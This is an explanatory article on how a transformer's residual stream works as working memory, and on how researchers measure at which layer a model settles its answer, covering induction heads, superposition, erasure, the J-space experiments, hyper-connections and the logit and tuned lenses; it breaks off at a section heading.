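# The residual stream as working memory, and how much of its depth a transformer uses

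## What is the residual stream, and what is meant by "a poor man's adaptive compute"?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Every token passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. The number of layers is the model's depth, and one run through all of them is a forward pass. The network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

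The March 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* contains two comparisons for the residual stream. At the time, Douglas worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken studied how language models work internally at Anthropic. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked how much of the gain from scaling comes from bigger models and how much from more computation in each call. He mentioned adaptive compute, the idea that a system should use more computation on harder inputs.

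Bricken answered that longer text already means more forward passes. He also mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which runs one of its modules several times (he thought five, from memory) and refines its solution each time. He called the residual stream a kind of "poor man's adaptive compute", since the model always gets all of its layers but doesn't have to use them.

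The remark was part of a reply to the common objection that the brain is recurrent and can send a signal through the same circuits many times, while a transformer cannot. Bricken partly agreed, since a person spends longer on a hard question, which would correspond to more forward passes. But he thought the number of loops was finite, and pointed to nested clauses in human language, which in practice go only five to seven levels deep. "And can you not just add more layers?" he asked. By this argument, a deep enough stack of layers can replace a loop, provided the extra layers do no harm when the input is easy.

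About three minutes later, Patel asked what the residual stream was. Bricken described a boat going down a river, with small side streams where it can pick up passengers or information. Douglas said he thought of the residual stream as the model's working memory, like a computer's RAM. He said the model reads in some information, does something with it, and perhaps reads in something else later.

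### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Bricken's example was the unfinished sentence "the cat sat on the". Suppose the model splits it into five tokens, one for each word. It looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token, and these five embeddings are the starting values of five residual streams. The vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

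At this point the fifth stream holds information about the word "the" and nothing about cats or sitting. If the model predicted the next word here, it could use only statistics about which words tend to follow "the". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper behind the read-and-write description of transformers, analyzes this case, a transformer with no layers, which can at best reproduce the frequencies of word pairs.

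Each layer consists of two sublayers, and the first of them, attention, moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the fifth stream by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies all five streams by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each token. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and the head turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a last matrix and adds the result to the fifth stream. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, with A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j and v_j for the value at j:

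r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and the head adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i.

Some heads might in this way bring "sat" and "on" into the fifth stream, and others "cat".

The second sublayer, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward sublayer), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get the values of a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. In the fifth stream, it might combine "cat", "sat" and "on" into something that makes words for soft furnishings more likely. This split between the two sublayers is only an illustration, since a trained model can spread such a step over many heads and neurons in several layers.

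After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, perhaps "mat", and appends it to the text. The new token's embedding starts a sixth residual stream.

### The update equations

Most of this fits into two lines. Let h be the residual stream as it enters a layer. In a pre-normalisation transformer, the usual design today, the layer computes

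h' = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h'' = h' + MLP(Norm(h'))

and h'' enters the next layer. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give these equations for Llama and Qwen, two families of openly available models from Meta and Alibaba. In both lines, the sublayer reads a rescaled copy, while h itself goes forward as it was and merely receives an addition.

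*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes the older design, which applies Norm to the sum after every sublayer and so changes the scale of the stream itself each time. Zyphra's newer *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* replaces plain addition with rotations of the stream's direction, so the two equations do not describe its model.

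Write a_l for what the attention sublayer of layer l adds and m_l for what its MLP adds. Applying the equations L times, for a model with L layers, gives

h_L = h_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_{L−1} + m_{L−1}).

The final vector is the embedding h_0 plus the sum of everything the sublayers wrote. McCormick (2025) describes this sum for Llama 3 8B. If each value that an attention head can fetch from a token counts as a separate message, a text of 8,192 tokens yields about 8 million messages. The output vector is the input embedding plus weighted sums of these messages and of the MLP neurons' outputs.

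One term in the sum, the embedding h_0, reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer, and it can still affect the prediction there. Engineers call this route the identity path. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it often helps with simple word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Anything a layer writes also stays in the sum to the end, unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative.

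The terms of the sum are not independent, because each sublayer computes its write from the total of all earlier writes. Removing the write of layer 10, for example, also changes the writes of layers 11 onwards.

### How an answer can survive a layer

Bricken's phrase only makes sense if a layer can leave a finished answer unchanged. Suppose that, halfway up the stack, applying the unembedding to the fifth stream would already rank "mat" first, 2 logits ahead of "sofa" and so about seven times as probable. The remaining layers still run and add to the stream. "Mat" stays ahead of "sofa" unless their combined additions, put through the unembedding, favour "sofa" by more than 2 logits.

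A layer can meet this condition by writing almost nothing. Csordás and colleagues measure the size of a layer's write, h_{l+1} − h_l, relative to the size of the stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio drops sharply around the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. Part of the decline comes from the architecture, because the stream grows as writes accumulate. A write of constant size therefore has less and less effect on the stream's direction, and training has to make later writes larger for them to matter as much as early ones.

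A layer can also write a lot in directions that the unembedding barely uses. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the embedding and unembedding mostly interact with a relatively small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. Writes to these other dimensions still affect the output, because they make the vector longer and the final normalisation then shrinks the part that carries the answer. This moves all the logits closer together, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

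The third way is to strengthen what is already there. Csordás and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between each write and the stream. They interpret a cosine near zero as new information, a negative one as erasure and a positive one as reinforcement. In Llama 3.1 70B, after the earliest layers, most layers in the first half tend to erase, and those in the second half tend to reinforce. They acknowledge that the measure is rough. A write that both reinforces an old feature and adds a new one shows up only as reinforcement, and a model can pack many features into overlapping directions (superposition), which makes the cosine even harder to interpret.

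So the size of a layer's write doesn't determine whether the prediction changes. A layer may write a great deal without changing the prediction, and a small write may be enough to reverse it when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. "The cat sat on the" fills five columns. Each token's residual stream runs up its column, and attention carries information rightward, from earlier tokens to later ones.

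Attention carries information only from one layer to the next. The keys and values at a layer are computed from the streams as they entered that layer, so a token at layer 20 can read what earlier tokens' streams contained at that point, but not what layer 20 or later layers added. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this as an arrow from position i after layer ℓ to position j after layer ℓ + 1, where i is not later than j. A token can still read rich information this way because, as Bricken pointed out in the first interview, the keys and values from the second layer on are already built from mixtures of earlier tokens.

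Suppose layer 60 of an 80-layer model computes something useful at the last "the". When the model processes the next token, layers 61 to 80 can read that result through attention, but layers 1 to 60 cannot. The result can reach those earlier layers only by influencing which token the model emits, because that token's embedding is the input to layer 1 at the next position. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

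Patel and Douglas disagreed about this in the 2024 interview. Patel said that a model which reasons by writing out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, passes on only one token's worth of information at each step, although the residual stream contained far more. Douglas objected that each forward pass also leaves behind keys and values, which later tokens can read. The grid shows that both were partly right. The keys and values are a second, much wider channel, but they carry information only upwards through the layers, so it can return to the first layer only through the emitted token.

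Fan and colleagues showed how much this can reduce accuracy in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task the model had to follow 100 simple program statements that set, raised or lowered variables, sometimes only if a condition was met. Every time a statement changes a variable, the new value appears one layer further up, until no layers remain. With three variables, a standard transformer with four layers reached 33.7% accuracy, and doubling the layers to eight raised this to only 47.4%. A modified version, in which every layer could read a summary of all layers at earlier positions, reached 99.1%.

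Tirosh and colleagues report a similar gap on a task where a two-layer model must track how a series of permutations rearranges five objects. The standard transformer did no better than chance at 12 or more steps, even with eight times the training. A model of the same depth that also received its own previous output distribution as input solved 12 steps every time. These results show why depth is a scarce resource within one forward pass. But the models are tiny and the tasks were made to expose the limit, so the figures don't measure how often a large language model reaches that limit on ordinary text.

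### What "adaptive" can mean here

Every layer runs on every token. The processor carries out the same matrix multiplications whether a layer's write is large or close to zero, and whether the next token is the second half of a familiar name or the result of a multiplication. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, regardless of difficulty. Google's *AdaTape* (2023), a post on adaptive computation, counts GPT-3 and Google's PaLM among the networks with a fixed computation budget, unlike designs such as the Universal Transformer that vary the number of layers for each input. In an ordinary transformer, then, "adaptive" can refer only to how much useful work the layers do. An easy token saves no time or electricity, which is presumably what makes this the poor man's version.

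The two comparisons combine three claims that need different evidence. Douglas's working-memory claim is that layers leave intermediate results in the residual stream, and later layers read them and build on them. Researchers can test this by checking what the stream contains and whether later layers depend on those contents.

The early-answer claim is that a transformer often computes the answer in its earlier layers and carries it unchanged through the rest. Testing this requires finding the layer where the answer appears and checking whether later layers change it.

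The adaptive-depth claim is that a model uses more layers on harder inputs. This is the strongest of the three claims, and testing it requires comparing easy and hard inputs in the same model, with a clear definition of what counts as using a layer.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If a model with 80 layers settled every answer at layer 40, whether easy or hard, the early-answer claim would be true and the adaptive-depth claim false. If easy answers settled at layer 70 and hard ones at layer 78, depth would adapt to difficulty, but hardly any answer would come early. A model could also use its stream as working memory in every layer and reach every answer only in the last one.

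In March 2024, Bricken said that the layers are available and that the model doesn't have to use them. This is only part of the early-answer and adaptive-depth claims, since he did not say that the unused layers come at the end or that difficulty determines how many there are.

Bricken went further in a second interview in May 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Patel noted that models already vary how much computation they spend on each answer by writing more or fewer tokens, and asked whether they would also vary it for each token. Bricken replied that people had "forever" called the residual stream and its many layers poor man's adaptive compute, and that if the model already knows an answer, it will compute it in the first few layers and then pass it through. This is the early-answer claim, restricted to answers the model already knows. It suggests that other answers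 need more layers, but Bricken did not say so, nor did he say how the number of layers would grow with difficulty. "The first few layers" is also a much stronger claim than "before the last layer", and it can be checked by measurement.

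## In what sense is the residual stream a working memory?

A person's working memory is the small amount of information they keep at hand during a task, such as the carried digit in a long addition. The intermediate results in a residual stream would have a similar role. Elhage and colleagues usually call the stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers can affect one another only through it.

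### How a layer stores something for a later one

Normalisation is the only non-linear step between the output matrix one sublayer writes with and the input matrix a later one reads with. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the two matrices and treat the product, which they call virtual weights, as a direct connection between the sublayers. The later sublayer responds strongly to what the earlier one writes if the product is large, even with 30 layers between them, and not at all if the product is zero.

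An attention head usually reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so two heads can easily work in separate subspaces (sets of directions) and never interact. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained language models, describes narrow channels of this kind, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2.

A stream with four dimensions is enough to show how storing, reading and erasing work. Suppose that the stream at the last word of "the cat sat on the" is (2, 0, 0, 0). An attention head finds "cat" and records that the subject is an animal. It uses the direction u = (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and writes with strength 3. The stream becomes

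(2, 0, 0, 0) + 3u = (2, 1.8, 2.4, 0).

A neuron in a later MLP has u as its input weights. It takes the inner product of u and the stream by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3. This recovers the strength exactly. If the neuron has a threshold of 1, it outputs the amount above 1, or zero if there is none. Here it outputs 2, which the MLP can use to favour words for places where cats sit. (The sums here leave out what the MLP writes.) Later still, a third component reads the same 3 and writes −3u, which returns the stream to (2, 0, 0, 0) and erases the item.

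Now suppose another head records that the verb is in the past tense, with strength 2 along v = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The inner product of u and v is 0.48, so they are not at right angles, and reading either item also picks up some of the other.

| State of the stream | Vector | Read along u | Read along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "animal" stored | (2, 1.8, 2.4, 0) | 3 | 1.44 |
| Only "past tense" stored | (2, 0, 1.2, 1.6) | 0.96 | 2 |
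| Both stored | (2, 1.8, 3.6, 1.6) | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| Both stored, then "animal" erased | (2, −0.58, 0.43, 1.6) | 0 | 1.54 |

With both items present, the neuron and the erasing component each read 3.96 instead of 3. The erasing component therefore subtracts too much, and "past tense" drops from 2 to 1.54. But the second row shows why a model can tolerate some overlap. When only "past tense" is present, a read along u returns 0.96, which is below the neuron's threshold, so the neuron outputs nothing.

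### Induction heads

The best-known case of one layer reading what another wrote is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text has mentioned the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, the head finds the token that followed the earlier "D" and makes the model more likely to predict "urs" next.

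This takes two layers. In the first, a head copies information about each token into the next token's stream. The stream at "urs" then contains both "urs" and the fact that the previous token was "D". In the second, the induction head computes its keys from these updated streams. The query at the new "D" matches keys that contain "previous token: D", so most of the attention goes to the earlier "urs". The head copies that token's identity into the stream at the new "D", where it raises the score of "urs" as the next token. A model with one attention layer can't do this, because its keys come straight from the embeddings and contain nothing about neighbouring tokens.

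Elhage and colleagues checked this explanation against the weights. In their two-layer model, the product of matrices that connects earlier outputs to later keys was large for only one first-layer head, the one that attends mainly to the previous token. The induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common word pairs doesn't help. The working-memory claim is literally true in this small model, because a second-layer head depends on a specific item that a first-layer head stored. However, most heads in the model made little use of what other heads had written and worked more or less directly from the embeddings.

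### How much fits into one stream

In four dimensions, at most four directions can all be at right angles to one another, so at most four items can avoid interfering. The residual stream of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so it has room for at most 8,192 such items. But the model's 80 MLPs have 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million in total, which is 280 for every dimension. All of them read from the stream and write to it. Because of ratios like this, Elhage and colleagues expected space in the stream to be in very high demand.

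Most interpretability researchers think that models use superposition to store many more items than the residual stream has dimensions. Each item gets its own direction, and these directions are only nearly at right angles. In a wide stream the items interfere little with one another, because two directions picked at random in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.5 in four dimensions but only 0.011 in 8,192.

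The small overlaps add up when many items are present. If a stream with d dimensions holds k items of strength 1 along random directions, a read along another direction should return zero but has a typical error of √(k/d). With 25 items in 8,192 dimensions, the error is about 0.055, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would almost never activate because of it. With 800 items, the error is about 0.31, and the same neuron would activate for roughly one absent item in 18.

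Across all possible texts, a residual stream can hold far more different items than its width, but the number it holds at any one moment has to stay well below that width. A trained model can do better than random directions, for example by placing items that often occur together at right angles and letting the directions of items that rarely do overlap. The estimate also assumes that each component that reads the stream uses a single direction and a simple threshold.

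### Do models erase what they no longer need?

If space is scarce, a model would benefit from deleting old items. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that models do this. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they respond to an item by writing its negative. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and seem to write back the negative of part of what they read. But both patterns could also come from deleting an item only under certain conditions, which would be an ordinary computation rather than a way to free space.

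Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one item from the moment of writing to its removal. They used GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. If b is what a component wrote and a is the stream at a later point, their projection ratio is

(a · b) / ‖b‖².

The ratio is 1 if all of the write remains along that direction and 0 if none of it does. For one head in the first layer, the median ratio over 300 text samples stayed at about 1 from the write through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer.

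Six of the eight heads in that third layer wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed about 91% of the first head's output in the median case, and more than 100% in some cases. To check that these heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input to the heads' values and changed nothing else. The heads then mostly stopped erasing, and the ratio after the third attention sublayer was 0.91.

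This is good causal evidence of erasure, though from one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues did not show that another component then used the cleared direction, so it is still a guess that models erase to free space. The cosine measure of Csordás and colleagues also suggests erasure in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but it can't track individual items.

Erasure also misleads anyone who judges a component only by what it writes to the residual stream. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom". Applying the unembedding to the first-layer head's output suggests the head favours "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, its output favoured "bottom" just as much, so the head can't have been responding to the content of the prompt. Across a sample of ordinary text, the six erasing heads cancelled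 on average about 61% of the head's apparent effect on the logit gap between the top two predicted tokens.

### How far the comparison with RAM holds

Each cell in a computer's RAM has a numbered address. A program can calculate an address while it runs, read the value stored there, and overwrite it.

Directions in the residual stream play the role that addresses play in RAM. Single coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A bigger difference from RAM is that training fixes the directions in the weights, so a layer in an ordinary transformer reads the same directions for every input. The layer can't compute new directions to read during the forward pass, though its output still depends on the values it reads.

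Storing by addition is also weaker than overwriting. To change an item from 3 to 5, a component has to read the 3 and add 2 along the same direction. If other items overlap with that direction, the component reads the wrong number and makes the wrong correction. The component also has to come later in the stack than the one whose write it corrects. In GELU-4L, the first-layer head's output stayed in the stream through the whole second layer before anything removed it.

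Each token has its own residual stream, whereas a computer's programs can share one RAM. The total memory therefore grows with the length of the text, but the capacity at each position stays fixed. An attention head can read information from an earlier token's stream but can't write to it.

Tokens share only their keys and values. These are closer to addressable memory, because a head computes its query during the forward pass and can look for a token by its content, as the induction head does. Later tokens can read these entries but not alter them. The entries also outlast the forward pass that produced them, while the model discards the residual streams once it has the next token's probabilities. A residual stream is perhaps more like a processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, and the keys and values are more like RAM that a program can add to but not edit.

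In some recent models, even this shared record isn't exact. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two open models that can handle a million tokens. They compress the keys and values of groups of tokens into fewer entries, and one of their two kinds of attention also keeps a small set of recent keys and values uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger model's store of keys and values takes up 10% of the space that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, would need.

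### The J-space experiments

Induction heads and GELU-4L are small enough for researchers to trace single components. For large models, the most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), in which Anthropic researchers looked for stored items in Claude. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many specialised processes can read. The experiments mostly test a more modest claim, that a model keeps intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use.

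Their method starts from small changes. If someone nudges the stream at layer ℓ, the nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final streams at that position and at later ones. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian, and Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying by the unembedding W_U gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so together they can span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of combinations of only a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the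 variance in the stream.

In their main experiment, they measure how much of the stream lies along the directions for two tokens, then swap the two amounts at every position across a band of layers, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changes the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with one unstated step like this, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

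Swaps of an intermediate item such as "spider" take effect about 17% earlier than swaps of an answer such as "8". If the first swap worked only by replacing a bit of "8" already contained in the "spider" direction, both should take effect at the same depth. With the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 answers correctly, the values 21, 42 and 49 also reach the top of the readout at successively later layers.

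A memory should also let different computations use the same item. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the stream while asking the model for the country's capital, language or continent, and the answers changed to match. They tried 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original item had been only weakly present in the J-space.

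To test whether these directions are better than others for changing an answer, the researchers built representations of intermediate items without using the Jacobian and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. So a small part of the stream has most of the influence on the answer in these reasoning tasks.

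Much of what the stream stores is still outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, but numbers appear in the J-space only if someone asks for the count. In one passage, the model answered 46, and a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties made it answer 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke the line when it was continuing the text. The model seems to read the count from different places in the stream for the two tasks.

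Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, brought accuracy close to zero on questions with an unstated step. It hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model withstood the removal much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, as one would expect if written text can take over some of the storage.

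The capacity figures are surprisingly low. At a typical position, about 25 of the token directions are active, but many of them represent the same thing. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far are present anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. By the estimate above, 25 active directions should interfere little in a stream of several thousand dimensions, so a lack of dimensions is unlikely to be what limits the number to six, though Anthropic hasn't published Claude's width.

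### Replies to the J-space study

Anthropic published several invited replies with the study, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the reply most relevant to working memory. He accepts that models have a space where they store some intermediate variables during a forward pass, and says he had expected one. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about its structure, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold for other models.

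Nanda and two collaborators repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had only a weak effect on which item the model reported. On questions with an unstated step, swaps seemed to work at first, but swapping in the answer always had a stronger effect than swapping the intermediate item. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. A model could represent "France" and "Paris" as one general idea of Frenchness plus "country" or "capital", and then it wouldn't need to work out the country before the city. The arithmetic and rhyme-planning experiments failed altogether, which he says might be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

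Nanda also regards the J-space as only an approximation of the real store. It has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can miss ideas that take several tokens to express. Many models split 22 into separate digits, for example, but may well have a single direction for it internally. This limitation, which Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge, might explain why swaps of number words did so badly.

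Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, are enthusiastic but list differences from the brain. In people, recurrent signals keep an item active, but a transformer's forward pass largely lacks such signals. The J-space also has no neurons of its own, since its directions use the same units that carry everything else.

The working-memory claim depends more on whether later layers use the intermediate items than on the comparison with the brain. The swaps in Claude are strong evidence that later layers do use them. The failures on Qwen make it unclear how general this result is, particularly for arithmetic.

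### Is one stream a bottleneck?

If a stream of fixed width held transformers back, widening it should improve them. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, do this without making the layers themselves any bigger. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper, describe and extend the design. Each token gets n parallel streams, typically four, and the model updates them as

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l).

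Here X_l is a table with n rows, one for each stream, and F_l is an ordinary sublayer. A_l combines the rows into a single vector of the usual width for the sublayer to read, C_l sets how much of the sublayer's output goes into each row, and B_l mixes the rows with one another. All three depend partly on the input, which gives the model a little of the run-time control over reading and writing that an ordinary stream lacks.

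Xie and colleagues measured how much each part contributes. With A, B and C fixed so that every sublayer reads the average of the rows and writes equally to all of them, rows that start identical stay identical, and the model in effect has a single stream. Learning B alone lowered the training loss by 0.022, and learning all three lowered it by 0.027. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from mixing what was already in the streams, and the rest from choosing where to read and write. This may be because B lets a model weaken or strengthen old writes directly, whereas an ordinary transformer would need a head or a neuron to do it.

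The mixing also makes training unstable. The matrices B multiply together over many layers, and nothing constrains the size of their product. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that this product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000, whereas an ordinary stream would pass it on unchanged. The loss also jumped after about 12,000 training steps. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to one. Each new row of the stream is then a weighted average of the old rows, and the total across the rows stays the same.

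Using four streams also increases memory traffic. For each sublayer, unoptimised hyper-connections read about ten times as many numbers per token as an ordinary stream and write 13 times as many. With specially written code, Xie and colleagues reduced mHC's extra training time to 6.7%.

The restriction on B means that a model can only average its streams, which tends to make them more alike. If two streams each take 5% of their content from the other at every sublayer, the difference between them shrinks by a tenth each time, and only about 1.5% of it is left after 40 sublayers. A model can avoid this by hardly mixing its streams, but then it loses most of the benefit. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proposes a different constraint on the grounds that the restriction on B limits what the network can express.

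DeepSeek used mHC in both *DeepSeek-V4* models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. But the company changed the attention design and the training algorithm at the same time, so we can't tell from the models' benchmark scores how much the extra streams helped. Researchers have also only recently begun to study how trained models use their parallel streams. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) tries to partly determine this use in advance by training different streams for different objectives.

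Other designs change the form of the store. Xie and colleagues mention the Residual Matrix Transformer, which replaces the vector with a memory matrix, and MUDDFormer, which adds input-dependent connections between layers. These connections let a layer draw on particular earlier layers as well as the running total.

The hyper-connections results suggest that a single stream is a mild bottleneck. If the loss is in nats, a drop of 0.027 means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7% more probability in the geometric mean. This is a useful gain in an expensive training run, since it takes little extra arithmetic, but it is small for a working memory four times as large. The results don't show how much room a model could use, because each sublayer still reads a single vector of the original width.

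## How can we tell at which layer a model has its answer?

The early-answer claim and the adaptive-depth claim are both about the layer by which a model has its answer. Researchers have several methods for measuring this, and they can give different layers for the same prompt. The disagreement comes partly from the methods themselves and partly from the fact that "has its answer" can mean different things.

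One prompt in the J-space experiments is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the answer is 8. The answer is decodable at a layer if some procedure can recover it from the residual stream there. The model uses the stream's contents at or after a layer if replacing them at that layer would change the output. The answer is settled at a layer if 8 is the top prediction there and at every later layer. In an 80-layer model, a classifier might recover 8 at layer 20, by layer 45 the last position might contain everything needed to produce it, and from layer 60 on it might stay the top prediction.

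For the early-answer claim, it isn't enough to find the answer decodable in an early layer, because later layers could still change it.

### The logit lens

The simplest instrument applies the end of the model to the middle. If h_l is the residual stream after layer l, the logit lens computes

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l)),

where W_U is the unembedding and Norm the final normalisation. This amounts to setting everything that the later layers write to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

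A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 with GPT-2. In the largest version, which has 48 layers, the first few readings were sometimes nonsense. The next ones were plausible but wrong words, and the readings then moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction, often getting close to it well before the last layer. One of the exceptions was a prompt where the model could copy the correct next word, "plasma", from an earlier, almost identical phrase, but the word ranked first only in the last few layers.

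The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens works, because a model may store its answer in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that a stream has three entries, and the unembedding takes the logit of "8" from the first and the logit of "6" from the second. At layer 20 the stream is (0, 0, 3), so the logit lens gives "8" and "6" a probability of 50% each. A later layer reads the 3 in the last entry and writes 3 into the first, which raises the probability of "8" to about 95%. The answer shows up in the logit lens only after the later layer, although the stream at layer 20 already determined it.

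The logit lens fails in similar ways in real models. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

The lens can also be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, once for the lens (q) and once for the final output (p). They compared the two averages with the KL divergence,

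KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

which is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p favours. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the result was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and its much larger relative Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure. With a bias this large, some of the movement from layer to layer is predictable in advance and doesn't come from the model learning more about the prompt.

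### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct these problems. It transforms the stream before applying the logit lens:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)).

The vector b_l stands in for the average of what the later layers write, an amount the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A_l allows for information that lies along different directions at layer l than at the final layer. In the example with three entries, A_l could copy the third entry into the first, and the lens would then show the "8" at layer 20. For each layer, the researchers keep the model fixed and train A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output.

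In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity throughout, meaning its readings gave the actual next token more probability.

The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its prediction for the same prompt, a common measure of difficulty. On QQP, a test in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks.

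The tuned lens does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to four language models that process images, at the positions that represent parts of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one model and lowered it in the other three. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other in a small check on yes-or-no questions and found no sign that the choice mattered much to its results.

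### Does a trained lens see too much?

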